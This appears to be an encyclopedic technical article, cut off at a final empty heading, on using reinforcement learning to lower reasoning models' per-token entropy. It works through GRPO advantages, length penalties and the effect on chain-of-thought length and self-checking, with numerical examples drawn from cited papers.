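# Training reasoning models to lower their per-token entropy: shorter chains of thought and the loss of exploration

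## Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and per-token entropy

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to lower such a model's per-token entropy, which means making it less uncertain, on average, about each next token. Its reasoning then becomes much shorter and loses many of the passages where it checks a result or tries another approach. Most of the research on this kind of training concerns whether those passages are padding or help the model reach answers it would otherwise miss.

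Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws the token that marks the end. The chain of thought is the reasoning text before the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model of the same name that the Chinese company DeepSeek released openly. The model puts its chain of thought between two markers, so a program can separate it from the answer.

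These chains can be long. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used about 4,000 tokens per problem on school competition maths and about 14,000 on a harder competition. The model has seven billion parameters and learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. Because it is small and free to download, researchers often use it to test methods for shortening chains of thought.

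### Token entropy

Often the text so far all but settles the next token. After "2 + 3 =" a model puts nearly all its probability on "5", whereas at the start of a new sentence several continuations may be plausible. Token entropy puts a number on the difference. It is the Shannon entropy of the model's distribution over the next token:

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary at position t, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat.

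If a vocabulary has only four tokens, with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the likely token contributes about 0.03 nats to the entropy and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of about 0.17. Most of the entropy therefore comes from tokens the model will rarely draw. If the probabilities are instead (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), each token contributes about 0.35 nats and the total is about 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is about 1.2 for the first distribution and 4 for the second.

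Mean entropy is the average token entropy over a chain, with every token weighted equally. Suppose a ten-token chain has nine tokens at 0.17 nats and one at 1.39. Its mean is about 0.29, and the single open choice supplies nearly half of the sum. A chain with all ten tokens at 0.29 has the same mean but no open choice, so the mean doesn't show how uncertainty is distributed across the tokens. It also doesn't measure whether the model is right, since a model can be certain of a wrong answer. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) found in *PEAR* that mean entropy was consistently higher in the thinking phase than in the final answer across a range of reasoning models.

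### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning scores a model's output and makes high-scoring output more likely. It suits maths because a short program can check the final answer against the known one, so nobody has to judge the reasoning. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one reward for a correct final answer and another for correct use of the markers. Neither depended on the length or quality of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew steadily longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, in passages where the model went back over earlier steps. This is some evidence that the checking helped, although training can also reinforce a habit merely because it accompanies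 correct answers.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, GRPO samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, and scores each one against the rest of its group. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 rollouts per question. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ in a group of G, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

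The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout also gets the same advantage, so a decisive step and a needless repetition that both precede a right answer are reinforced equally.

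### The tests and pass@k

Four tests recur in this research. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, used all of them.

| Test | Questions | Content | Worth of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 40 | American Mathematics Competition, 2023 | 2.5 points |
| AIME24 | 30 | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2024 | 3.3 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | High-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty | 0.2 points |
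| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, four choices each | 0.5 points |

The science test comes from a larger set of 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set, while skilled non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour each with web access. Guessing gives 25%. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

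Scores on the small tests are noisy. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the standard error for a model that solves half of them is about nine percentage points, compared with a little over one point for a model that scores 90% on MATH500. Solving two more problems on AIME24 raises the score by about seven points, which is less than one standard error and therefore very weak evidence of improvement on its own.

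Researchers usually report pass@1, the share of problems that a single answer gets right. Some average it over many samples: Arora and Zanette drew ten answers to each AIME problem. Xiong and colleagues took one answer per problem with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The related measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is one minus the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong:

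1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers among ten samples, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78.

Variety among the samples matters for pass@k but not for pass@1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues varied the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution before sampling, and found that the best setting for one of their models was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Training can also affect the two measures differently. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The trained models did better at small k and the original models at large k. A method that lowers entropy could therefore look harmless at pass@1 even if the model no longer solves some problems it used to solve occasionally.

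### Overthinking

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave well-known early evidence that reasoning models "overthink". When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones to reach the same answer, and one response worked through 13 separate solutions. On three sets of maths problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. Later solutions often repeated earlier ones, and the models produced more solutions on easy problems than on hard ones.

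Newer measurements agree on the rough scale. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model as a judge to find the first step at which the correct answer appears, which was typically in the first third to half of the chain. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses a more demanding method, which cuts a chain after each step, has the model answer from the steps before the cut, and finds the earliest cut at which accuracy reaches its highest measured value. The share of thinking tokens after that cut is the "Overthinking Ratio".

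All of these measures use the correct answer to identify surplus text, but the model does not have that answer while it is reasoning. A check that confirms a correct result looks wasteful afterwards, yet the same habit of checking may correct a wrong result on another problem. In the data of Chen, Xu and colleagues, a later solution was the first correct one in the remaining cases (up to 8%).

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares short and long samples from the same model that follow the same reasoning plan. Across 25 models, extra tokens made almost no difference for independently trained reasoning models. They did help the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, and a blind analysis attributed the gain to text that validated and checked the work rather than to length itself. Many experiments on shortening use a model from that family, so some of the extra text they start with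 is useful.

### Charging for length

The most direct remedy is to put a price on tokens. Arora and Zanette gave a wrong answer zero and a right answer this reward:

1 − α · σ((L − mean L) / std L)

L is the length of the response, and the mean and standard deviation come from the correct rollouts for the same problem, so a hard problem can have a long chain without an extra penalty. The sigmoid function σ ranges from 0 to 1, so with α below 1, any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. At α = 0.1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses on MATH500 shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. At α = 0.2, its responses on AIME24 shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. The highest setting, 0.4, shortened responses so quickly that accuracy fell further.

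Some of these savings may not come from the penalty. Arora and Zanette saw responses shorten even at α = 0, and Huang and colleagues found that GRPO with a reward for correctness alone cut length by 8% to 12% in three models. The fair comparison for any shortening method is a model given the same training without the shortening term, because a comparison with the model before training overstates the method's effect.

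When every rollout in a group is correct, only the length term separates their rewards, and GRPO magnifies that small difference by dividing by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette worked through the case of rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest response gets an advantage of √3, about 1.73, whatever the value of α. A correct rollout gets the same advantage in a group where three-quarters fail. Setting α low to keep the penalty gentle may therefore make no difference. In their experiment, this normalisation caused a sharp drop in accuracy, and they left the division out. The same arithmetic applies to any secondary reward that GRPO normalises in this way, including one based on entropy.

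Other designs vary when and how they penalize length. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that writes a token target into the prompt and rewards the model for meeting it, and another that adjusts the penalty during training as accuracy changes. The common objection is that a token count ignores what the tokens contain. Xiong and colleagues call length rewards "content-blind", and *APR* (2026) argues that they risk removing necessary steps along with redundant ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps the penalty but applies most of it to steps of low importance.

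A length penalty that ignores content can evidently leave good steps in place, at least as far as test scores show, because a model that drops a step the answer depends on still loses the reward for correctness. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the crudest such penalty, cutting responses off at a limit, and attributed earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimisation. With a better training recipe, they shortened output by more than 70% and beat the accuracy of all previous baselines.

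### The older custom of rewarding high entropy

Entropy is an appealing alternative to counting tokens because it varies with what the model is writing. But rewarding low entropy reverses the long-standing practice of rewarding high entropy. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) trained agents on tasks that included Atari games, and added a bonus to the training objective in proportion to the entropy of the agent's choice of action. They found that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging the agent from settling too early on a fixed and inferior strategy. They credited the technique to Williams and Peng (1991).

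A language model's action is the next token, so the entropy in that bonus is token entropy, and rewarding low entropy reverses the bonus's sign. The obvious danger is entropy collapse, in which the model's samples hardly differ. An Atari agent tries alternatives mainly across many games, but a reasoning model can also try them within a single chain of thought, by dropping one approach and starting another. Low entropy may suppress either kind of exploration, and pass@k across separate samples can miss a loss of exploration within a chain.

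Xiong and colleagues reward entropy that falls over the course of the chain, but they also list an entropy coefficient of 0.0001 among their training settings. By the usual convention, this is the old bonus for keeping entropy up, with a very small weight.

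## The reward for low average entropy, step by step

Uniform entropy minimisation rewards low mean entropy over the chain of thought and weights every token equally, wherever it stands. Xiong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B this way as a comparison for their own reward. The reward can take this form:

r = −1 if the final answer is wrong

r = 1 − λ·H̄ if the final answer is right

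H̄ is the mean entropy in nats, and λ is its positive weight. The formula is a reconstruction, because Xiong and colleagues describe this run only in words, as optimising the average entropy over all tokens of the chain. They do print a formula for their own reward, which is −1 for a wrong answer and 1 plus a weighted entropy term for a right one. The reconstruction replaces that entropy term with negative mean entropy.

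Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a similar reward in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*. A wrong answer gets 0 and a right answer gets (1 + e^(−H̄) + 1)/2, which simplifies to 1 + ½e^(−H̄). At mean entropies below 0.5 nats, an extra 0.1 nats lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.03 to 0.05, as it would with λ between 0.3 and 0.5. They track a running average of entropy along the response and want it to rise and then fall. But the reward uses only the final value of that average, which is the mean over the whole response. Reordering the token entropies would therefore leave the reward unchanged, so this too is uniform entropy minimisation.

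### One training step

Training repeats the same cycle for each question:

1. The current model writes a group of rollouts. Xiong and colleagues used five.
2. The software records the token entropy at every position.
3. It averages those entropies over each rollout.
4. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
5. The formula turns the result of that check and the mean entropy into one reward per rollout.
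6. GRPO converts the group's rewards into advantages.
7. The update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each rollout according to its advantage.

Checking an answer requires only the text, but computing entropy also requires the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written instead. Huang and colleagues compute these probabilities from the "old" policy, the copy of the model that produced the rollouts. This matters when one batch of rollouts is used for several updates, because the recorded entropies stay the same even though the model has changed by the second update.

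They also depend on the sampling temperature. For example, the four-token distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.17 nats. A temperature of 1.5 flattens it to roughly (0.88, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) and raises the entropy to about 0.51 nats. Bin and colleagues include the temperature in their definition of entropy and used 1.5 for their main 4-billion-parameter model, while Xiong and colleagues sampled at 1.0. The same λ can therefore have different effects in different experiments.

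Entropy affects the reward only when the answer is right. If every rollout in a group is wrong, all the rewards are −1 and the model learns nothing from the question. Without this condition, the most confident wrong answers in such a group would get a positive advantage, and the model would learn to be more confident in wrong answers.

Bin and colleagues tested this by removing the gate when training Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 94.1% with the gate and 91.9% without it, a difference of a little over two standard errors. On AIME24, the ungated version scored one point higher, which is well within the noise. These results are modest evidence that the gate helps.

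With λ = 0.5, a right answer would earn less than a wrong one only if its mean entropy exceeded 4 nats. That is equivalent to choosing among about 55 equally likely tokens at a typical position, far more than in the examples here.

### Entropy as a loss and entropy as a reward

"Entropy minimisation" can refer to two operations. One treats entropy as a loss and reduces it directly by gradient descent on the model's weights. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages the token entropies of a response and differentiates that average. The method needs no reward, answer key or comparison between samples.

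Suppose that at some point in a chain the model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" a probability of 0.4. A model computes raw scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. One step down the slope of the entropy changes the logit of token i in proportion to:

pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

H is the entropy at that position, here 0.67 nats. The expression comes to about +0.10 for "so" and −0.10 for "wait". The more probable word gains probability regardless of which word the model wrote or whether the answer was right. In a choice between two words, the push is zero when they are equally likely and strongest when the leading word has a probability of about 0.82.

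An entropy reward is instead a fixed number attached to a finished rollout, and the update doesn't differentiate it. The update multiplies the rollout's advantage by the gradient of its tokens' log-probability, so a low-entropy rollout becomes more likely as a whole. If a rollout contains "wait" at the fork above and ends with a positive advantage, the update makes "wait" more likely. Its probability rises from 0.4 towards 0.5, and the entropy at that position initially goes up. The reward can favour an uncertain word if the text after it is certain enough, which the direct loss can't do.

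The two operations are halves of one derivative. If y is a rollout and π(y) its probability, the slope of the expected mean entropy is:

∇E[H̄] = E[H̄ · ∇ln π(y)] + E[∇H̄]

The first term covers changes in which texts the model writes, and the second covers changes in its uncertainty along a given text. A direct loss uses only the second term, while an entropy reward uses only the first, with the sign reversed because training maximises reward.

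Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried both operations in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. The direct loss needed only one sampled response per question because it doesn't compare responses. The reward version used four and took about 13 times as much computation. They also sharpened the model's distributions while it was answering, without training it. The most probable token at every position stayed the most probable, so sharpening alone would not have changed the text under greedy decoding.

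Xiong and colleagues list their "direct entropy minimization" run among entropy-based reward designs, although its name sounds like a loss. The older bonus for high entropy is normally part of the loss. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) criticises that bonus for raising entropy at the many positions where the next token should be nearly certain. A training run can combine a loss term that raises entropy with a reward that lowers it.

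### Summing and averaging

Agarwal and colleagues add up the token entropies, whereas the reward above averages them. This choice matters a great deal for a reward because rollouts differ in length. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026), which uses entropy to decide whether a question needs a chain of thought, could use either because it measures entropy over a fixed number of tokens, so the sum is the mean times a constant.

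Suppose two chains of thought have a mean entropy of 0.30 nats per token, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000. Their total entropies are 300 and 1,200 nats. A reward for low mean entropy is the same for both, while a reward for low total entropy is much higher for the shorter chain. Rewarding low total entropy therefore acts as a length penalty in which each token reduces the reward according to its own entropy. A "wait" at a point where the reasoning could continue in several ways reduces it a lot, while the "5" after "2 + 3 =" barely changes it.

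When the reward uses mean entropy, an additional token lowers the reward only if its entropy is above the average so far. If the 1,000-token chain continues for another 1,000 tokens at 0.05 nats each, its total entropy rises from 300 to 350 nats, but its mean falls from 0.30 to 0.175, so the longer chain gets a higher reward. A model can therefore increase its reward by adding predictable text, such as repetition. If training on mean entropy shortens chains, it must do so indirectly, by removing text that has above-average entropy or leads to more text that does.

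Total entropy and average entropy per token are easy to confuse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes the direct loss of Agarwal and colleagues as an average over tokens, although their formula is a sum. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "total entropy" of a response but divides the sum by the number of tokens.

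Agarwal and colleagues also tried using only the log-probability of the text that the model wrote as the reward. The expected value of this reward is the negative of the summed entropy, but the two can differ on individual rollouts. For example, if the model's next-token distribution is (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and it writes one of the unlikely tokens, the log-probability reward falls by 4.6 nats. The token-entropy reward falls by 0.17 nats whichever token the model picks. The log-probability is therefore a noisier measure of the model's uncertainty.

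Length can also affect the update, even when the entropy reward is averaged over tokens. The version of GRPO that Huang and colleagues use divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. With an advantage of +1, each token in a 2,000-token rollout is therefore reinforced four times as strongly as each token in an 8,000-token rollout. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones.

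### Five rollouts

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model writes five rollouts for a fairly hard question. Three are right, with mean entropies of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 nats, and two are wrong. The rewards are 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, −1 and −1. Their mean is 0.08 and their standard deviation is about 0.88. On an easier question, all five rollouts are right, with mean entropies from 0.30 to 0.50. Their rewards have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of only about 0.035.

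| Group | Answer | Mean entropy | Reward | Advantage | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Right | 0.30 | 0.85 | +0.87 | +0.77 |
| Mixed | Right | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
| Mixed | Right | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.76 | +0.67 |
| Mixed | Wrong (two rollouts) | Not counted | −1 | −1.22 | −1.08 |
| All right | Right | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.41 | +0.05 |
| All right | Right | 0.35 | 0.825 | +0.71 | +0.025 |
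| All right | Right | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| All right | Right | 0.45 | 0.775 | −0.71 | −0.025 |
| All right | Right | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.41 | −0.05 |

Entropy hardly matters in the mixed group. Without the entropy term, each right answer would have an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. The term changes these advantages by at most about 0.06, so every right answer still has a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

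The rollout with a mean entropy of 0.50 gets a reward of 0.75 in both groups, but its advantage is +0.76 in the mixed group and −1.41 in the other group. In that other group, GRPO pushes the probability of this right answer down more strongly than it did for the wrong answers to the harder question.

The reward that Bin and colleagues published gives nearly the same numbers, so the pattern doesn't depend on the details of the reconstructed formula. For the mixed group, the advantages are +0.87, +0.81, +0.77, −1.22 and −1.22. For the group of right answers, they range from +1.45 to −1.38.

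### Why λ cancels

When all the answers are right, the 1 in each reward disappears as GRPO subtracts the mean. What remains is λ times a difference in entropy. The standard deviation of the rewards is also λ times the standard deviation of the entropies, so the division removes λ:

Aᵢ = −λ(H̄ᵢ − mean H̄) / (λ · std H̄) = −(H̄ᵢ − mean H̄) / std H̄

With λ = 0.01, the five rewards would lie between 0.995 and 0.997, but the advantages would still run from +1.41 to −1.41. Arora and Zanette found the same effect with their length penalty, and *APR* describes it for a penalty on text written after the answer first appears. The group would also get exactly the same advantages if negative mean entropy were the only reward, which is the reward Prabhudesai and colleagues used to train their models. The correctness gate makes no difference on a question that the model always gets right, because it is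 open for every rollout.

Lowering λ reduces the influence of entropy in mixed groups but not in all-right groups. In the example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.01 shrinks the gap between the best and worst right answers in the mixed group from 0.11 to 0.002, while the gap in the all-right group stays at 2.83. A researcher who chooses a small λ to be cautious therefore still applies the same entropy pressure on easy questions and almost none elsewhere.

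The size of the entropy differences cancels too. Mean entropies of 0.400, 0.401, 0.402, 0.403 and 0.404 would give the same five advantages as the much wider range in the table. Differences that small may reflect only wording, but the update weights them as heavily as large ones.

Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal, so the cancellation is not quite exact. But a constant of one millionth would halve the advantages in this example only if λ fell to about 0.000014.

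How much this matters depends on how often a group contains only right answers. Bin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained on GSM8K, and Qwen3-4B gets about 93% of its test questions right before this training. If it does equally well on the training questions, at least two-thirds of groups of five will be entirely right. The model would then learn only about entropy from most of the questions that produce any learning. Xiong and colleagues chose harder training problems, which should make entirely right groups less common, at least at first.

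Xiong and colleagues present the comparison among right answers as an advantage of GRPO, since it favours the more efficient of several valid chains. They have a point, because a model that solves a question every time can probably solve it with less hesitation and still be right. But the same weights also produce the answers to hard questions. If the model learns on easy questions to avoid "wait", it may avoid it on hard ones too, where the mixed groups barely reward or punish entropy and so provide little training signal about when hesitation is useful.

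### Right answers with negative advantages

This can also happen when a few answers in the group are wrong. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so if nearly every rollout is right, some of the right ones can fall below the mean. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) makes this point about length penalties, using the example of 15 right answers out of 16. Under the entropy reward with λ = 0.5, if the mean entropies of the 15 right answers average 0.40 nats, any of them above 0.625 nats would get a negative advantage.

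A strong enough penalty can do the same when half the group is wrong. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three right and three wrong answers, in which a length penalty cuts the longest right answer's reward from 1 to 0.2 and its advantage from 1 to −0.17. In the mixed group of five above, λ would have to exceed about 3 to push down the right answer with the highest entropy. The reward of −1 for wrong answers helps prevent this by widening the gap between right and wrong. If wrong answers earned 0, as in many other designs, the entropy term would count about twice as much in mixed groups.

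Several changes to the algorithm would restrain the effect. *APR* recommends DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups containing both right and wrong answers. This removes the all-right groups, but it also loses the questions on which shortening is probably safest. Dr. GRPO, another variant, drops the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length. λ then has its intended effect again, and the largest push on the easy question shrinks from 1.41 to 0.05 (last column of the table). However, Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. *DRPO* keeps the reward for brevity but prevents it from turning a right answer's learning signal negative. Xiong et al. and Huang et al. kept the standard normalisation, so the cancellation applies to their experiments.

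### The limit on drift

The remaining restraint is the penalty for moving away from the reference copy of the model. This penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence equals a cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the trained model's output is under the reference model, minus the trained model's own entropy. Penalising it therefore slightly rewards keeping entropy up.

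These experiments give the penalty a low weight. Prabhudesai and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both set β to 0.001, and Xiong and colleagues used 0.005 for their own method. Agarwal and colleagues note that the penalty can raise entropy where the reference model is very uncertain, but they expect entropy minimisation to dominate at 0.001. Their objective has no group normalisation, so the penalty's entropy term cancels only a thousandth of the pressure towards low entropy.

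GRPO's normalisation makes the balance harder to predict. As a model's rollouts become more alike, their mean entropies differ less, but dividing by the standard deviation scales the differences back up. The advantages stay about as large as they were at the start until the differences are so small that the constant in the denominator outweighs the standard deviation.

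## Why lower entropy makes the chain shorter

Rewarding low mean entropy shortens chains of thought a great deal, even though the reward has no term for length and a model can increase it by adding predictable text. When Xiong and colleagues minimised mean entropy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its average response length over their four tests fell from about 8,500 tokens to about 2,700. The likely explanation is that uncertainty is concentrated where the model turns back to check its work, and the checking text tends to be less predictable than plain derivation. Making fewer checks therefore lowers the mean and also shortens the chain.

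### Where the entropy is

Most tokens in a chain have almost no entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports that, of more than a million tokens Qwen3-8B generated for AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01 nats and only a fifth were above 0.672. The lower half therefore contributes at most 0.005 nats to the mean, while the top fifth contributes at least 0.13. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found the same imbalance in 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total.

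In the Qwen3-8B data, the tokens with the highest average entropy include "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which connect one piece of reasoning to the next. The lowest-entropy tokens are mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can go several ways from them. In its test of whether the choice at these points matters, lowering the temperature only at tokens above 0.672 nats hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it only at the other tokens.

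Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, looked for uncertain passages rather than single tokens. They marked the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to MATH500, and kept a segment only if most of the tokens in a five-token window were marked. The most common words in these segments were expressions of doubt, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", and words that begin a check, such as "wait", "check" and "hold". Mathematical terms were much rarer in them.

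Guan and colleagues conclude that mean entropy works as a "soft count" of transition words. More exactly, it tracks their density, so it falls only if these words make up a smaller share of the text or the model becomes more certain where they occur.

Entropy is only a rough guide to forks, however. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that in models that reason about images as well as text, punctuation and function words often dominate single-token entropy, while a "but" that changes the direction of an argument can have very low entropy. Averaging entropy over four to eight consecutive tokens picked out the important points more reliably. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), entropy is high where the model could write either "company" or "company's", but the choice hardly affects the reasoning. A reward for low mean entropy penalises this kind of uncertainty as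 much as a real fork, so some of what training removes is probably variety of wording.

High entropy also doesn't show how much information a passage contains. Huang and colleagues deleted the highest-entropy tokens from finished chains and had Qwen3-4B answer from what was left. Accuracy held steady or improved with 60% to 80% of the tokens remaining, and they concluded that the deleted tokens mainly drove excessive exploration. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the benefit in maths to keeping the numbers, most of which are low-entropy tokens. On science questions, keeping low-entropy tokens was about as good as keeping random ones. When whole sentences were removed, selecting them by entropy was no better than selecting at random in any of six models. But all these tests delete tokens from existing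 text, so they don't measure how much further text a "wait" leads to, which is what matters for length.

### The effect of dropping a check

Suppose a chain has 1,000 tokens of derivation at 0.2 nats per token and five checking episodes of 300 tokens each at 0.4 nats per token. Its total entropy is 200 + 600 = 800 nats over 2,500 tokens, a mean of 0.32. Removing the checking episodes shortens the chain by 1,500 tokens and lowers the mean to 0.20. If both versions reach the right answer, the reward with λ = 0.5 is 0.84 for the long chain and 0.90 for the short one.

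The benefit of dropping an episode grows as fewer remain:

| Episodes left | Tokens | Mean entropy (nats) | Fall in the mean from the last cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 0.320 | – |
| 4 | 2,200 | 0.309 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 0.295 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.275 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 0.246 | 0.029 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.046 |

Removing the only remaining check lowers mean entropy about four times as much as removing one check out of five. A reward for low mean entropy therefore gives the model the strongest incentive to remove the last check, which is probably the one most worth keeping. A fixed penalty per token would reward each removal equally.

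Checking episodes lower the reward only if their entropy is above average. At 0.1 nats per token, they would raise it. The model could also keep all five episodes and raise the reward by writing them with more certainty. At 0.2 nats throughout, the mean would be 0.20 and the chain would be just as long.

GRPO can reinforce only differences among the sampled rollouts, and these probably differ more in how many checks they contain than in how certain each check is. Training is therefore probably more likely to drop checks than to make them more confident, although nothing in the reward favours dropping them. The run by Xiong and colleagues fits this account. After entropy minimisation, the chains had fewer steps and far fewer words such as "wait". The remaining steps were longer, so the chains evidently got shorter because the model dropped steps.

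### A branching model of length

Jiang and colleagues propose a simple mathematical model of how one uncertain token can lead to much more text. It starts from the effective number of options at that token, B = exp(H), and assumes that the language model begins another round of checking with probability:

q = 1 − exp(−αB)

The positive constant α sets how strongly uncertainty leads to checking. If q stays the same after every round, the number of rounds follows a geometric distribution, with an average of q/(1 − q) = exp(αB) − 1. Let ℓ₀ be the number of tokens needed to finish without further checking, and c the number of tokens in each round. The expected remaining length is then:

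L ≈ ℓ₀ + c(exp(αB) − 1)

Jiang and colleagues next restrict the model to αB ≤ 1, where exp(αB) − 1 lies between αB and 2αB. B is never less than 1, so ℓ₀ is at most ℓ₀B. Combining these facts gives:

c₁B ≤ L ≤ c₂B, with c₁ = cα and c₂ = ℓ₀ + 2cα

They conclude that the remaining length scales with B, the exponential of the token entropy.

With α = 0.2, c = 300 and ℓ₀ = 500, a token with 0.1 nats of entropy has a B of about 1.1, and the model predicts 0.25 further rounds and a remaining length of about 570 tokens. At 1.5 nats, B is about 4.5, and the model predicts 1.45 further rounds and a remaining length of about 935 tokens. B quadruples between the two cases, but the remaining length rises by less than two-thirds. The bounds at 1.5 nats are about 270 and 2,780 tokens.

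The proof is correct, but the bounds establish very little. The condition αB ≤ 1 keeps B between 1 and 1/α, and within that range almost any length lies between two fixed multiples of B. For example, a chain that always had exactly 500 tokens left, whatever its entropy, would still satisfy the inequality with c₁ = 500α and c₂ = 500. The substantive claim is the formula for L, in which length rises with entropy because the formula for q assumes that uncertainty leads to checking.

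Another weakness is the assumption that q is constant. Jiang and colleagues call this a local homogeneous approximation and defend it only for the text immediately after a high-entropy token. But a check is meant to change the uncertainty that prompted it. A check that confirms the result should make another check less likely, and one that finds an error may lead to a long repair. The model leaves out both effects, treats every round as equally long, and ignores whether checking makes the answer more accurate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a process that varies over time could give a different formula, and they treat their experiments as the main evidence.

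Chen, Guo and colleagues start from different assumptions and derive a different relationship between entropy and length. In one of their models, the text alternates between an exploratory state and a declarative one and can end only in the declarative state, so expected length rises linearly with the number of high-entropy tokens. In another, the chance of stopping at each token falls as entropy rises. All of these models produce longer chains under uncertainty because they assume, in some form, that uncertainty delays the end. They clarify the proposed mechanism but aren't independent evidence for it.

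Chen, Guo and colleagues also found that response length and the number of high-entropy tokens rose together during training. This too is weak support, because a longer response contains more tokens of almost every kind. The reward depends on the average entropy per token, so stronger support would have to show that this average is higher in long chains than in short ones.

### Entropy per token in long and short chains

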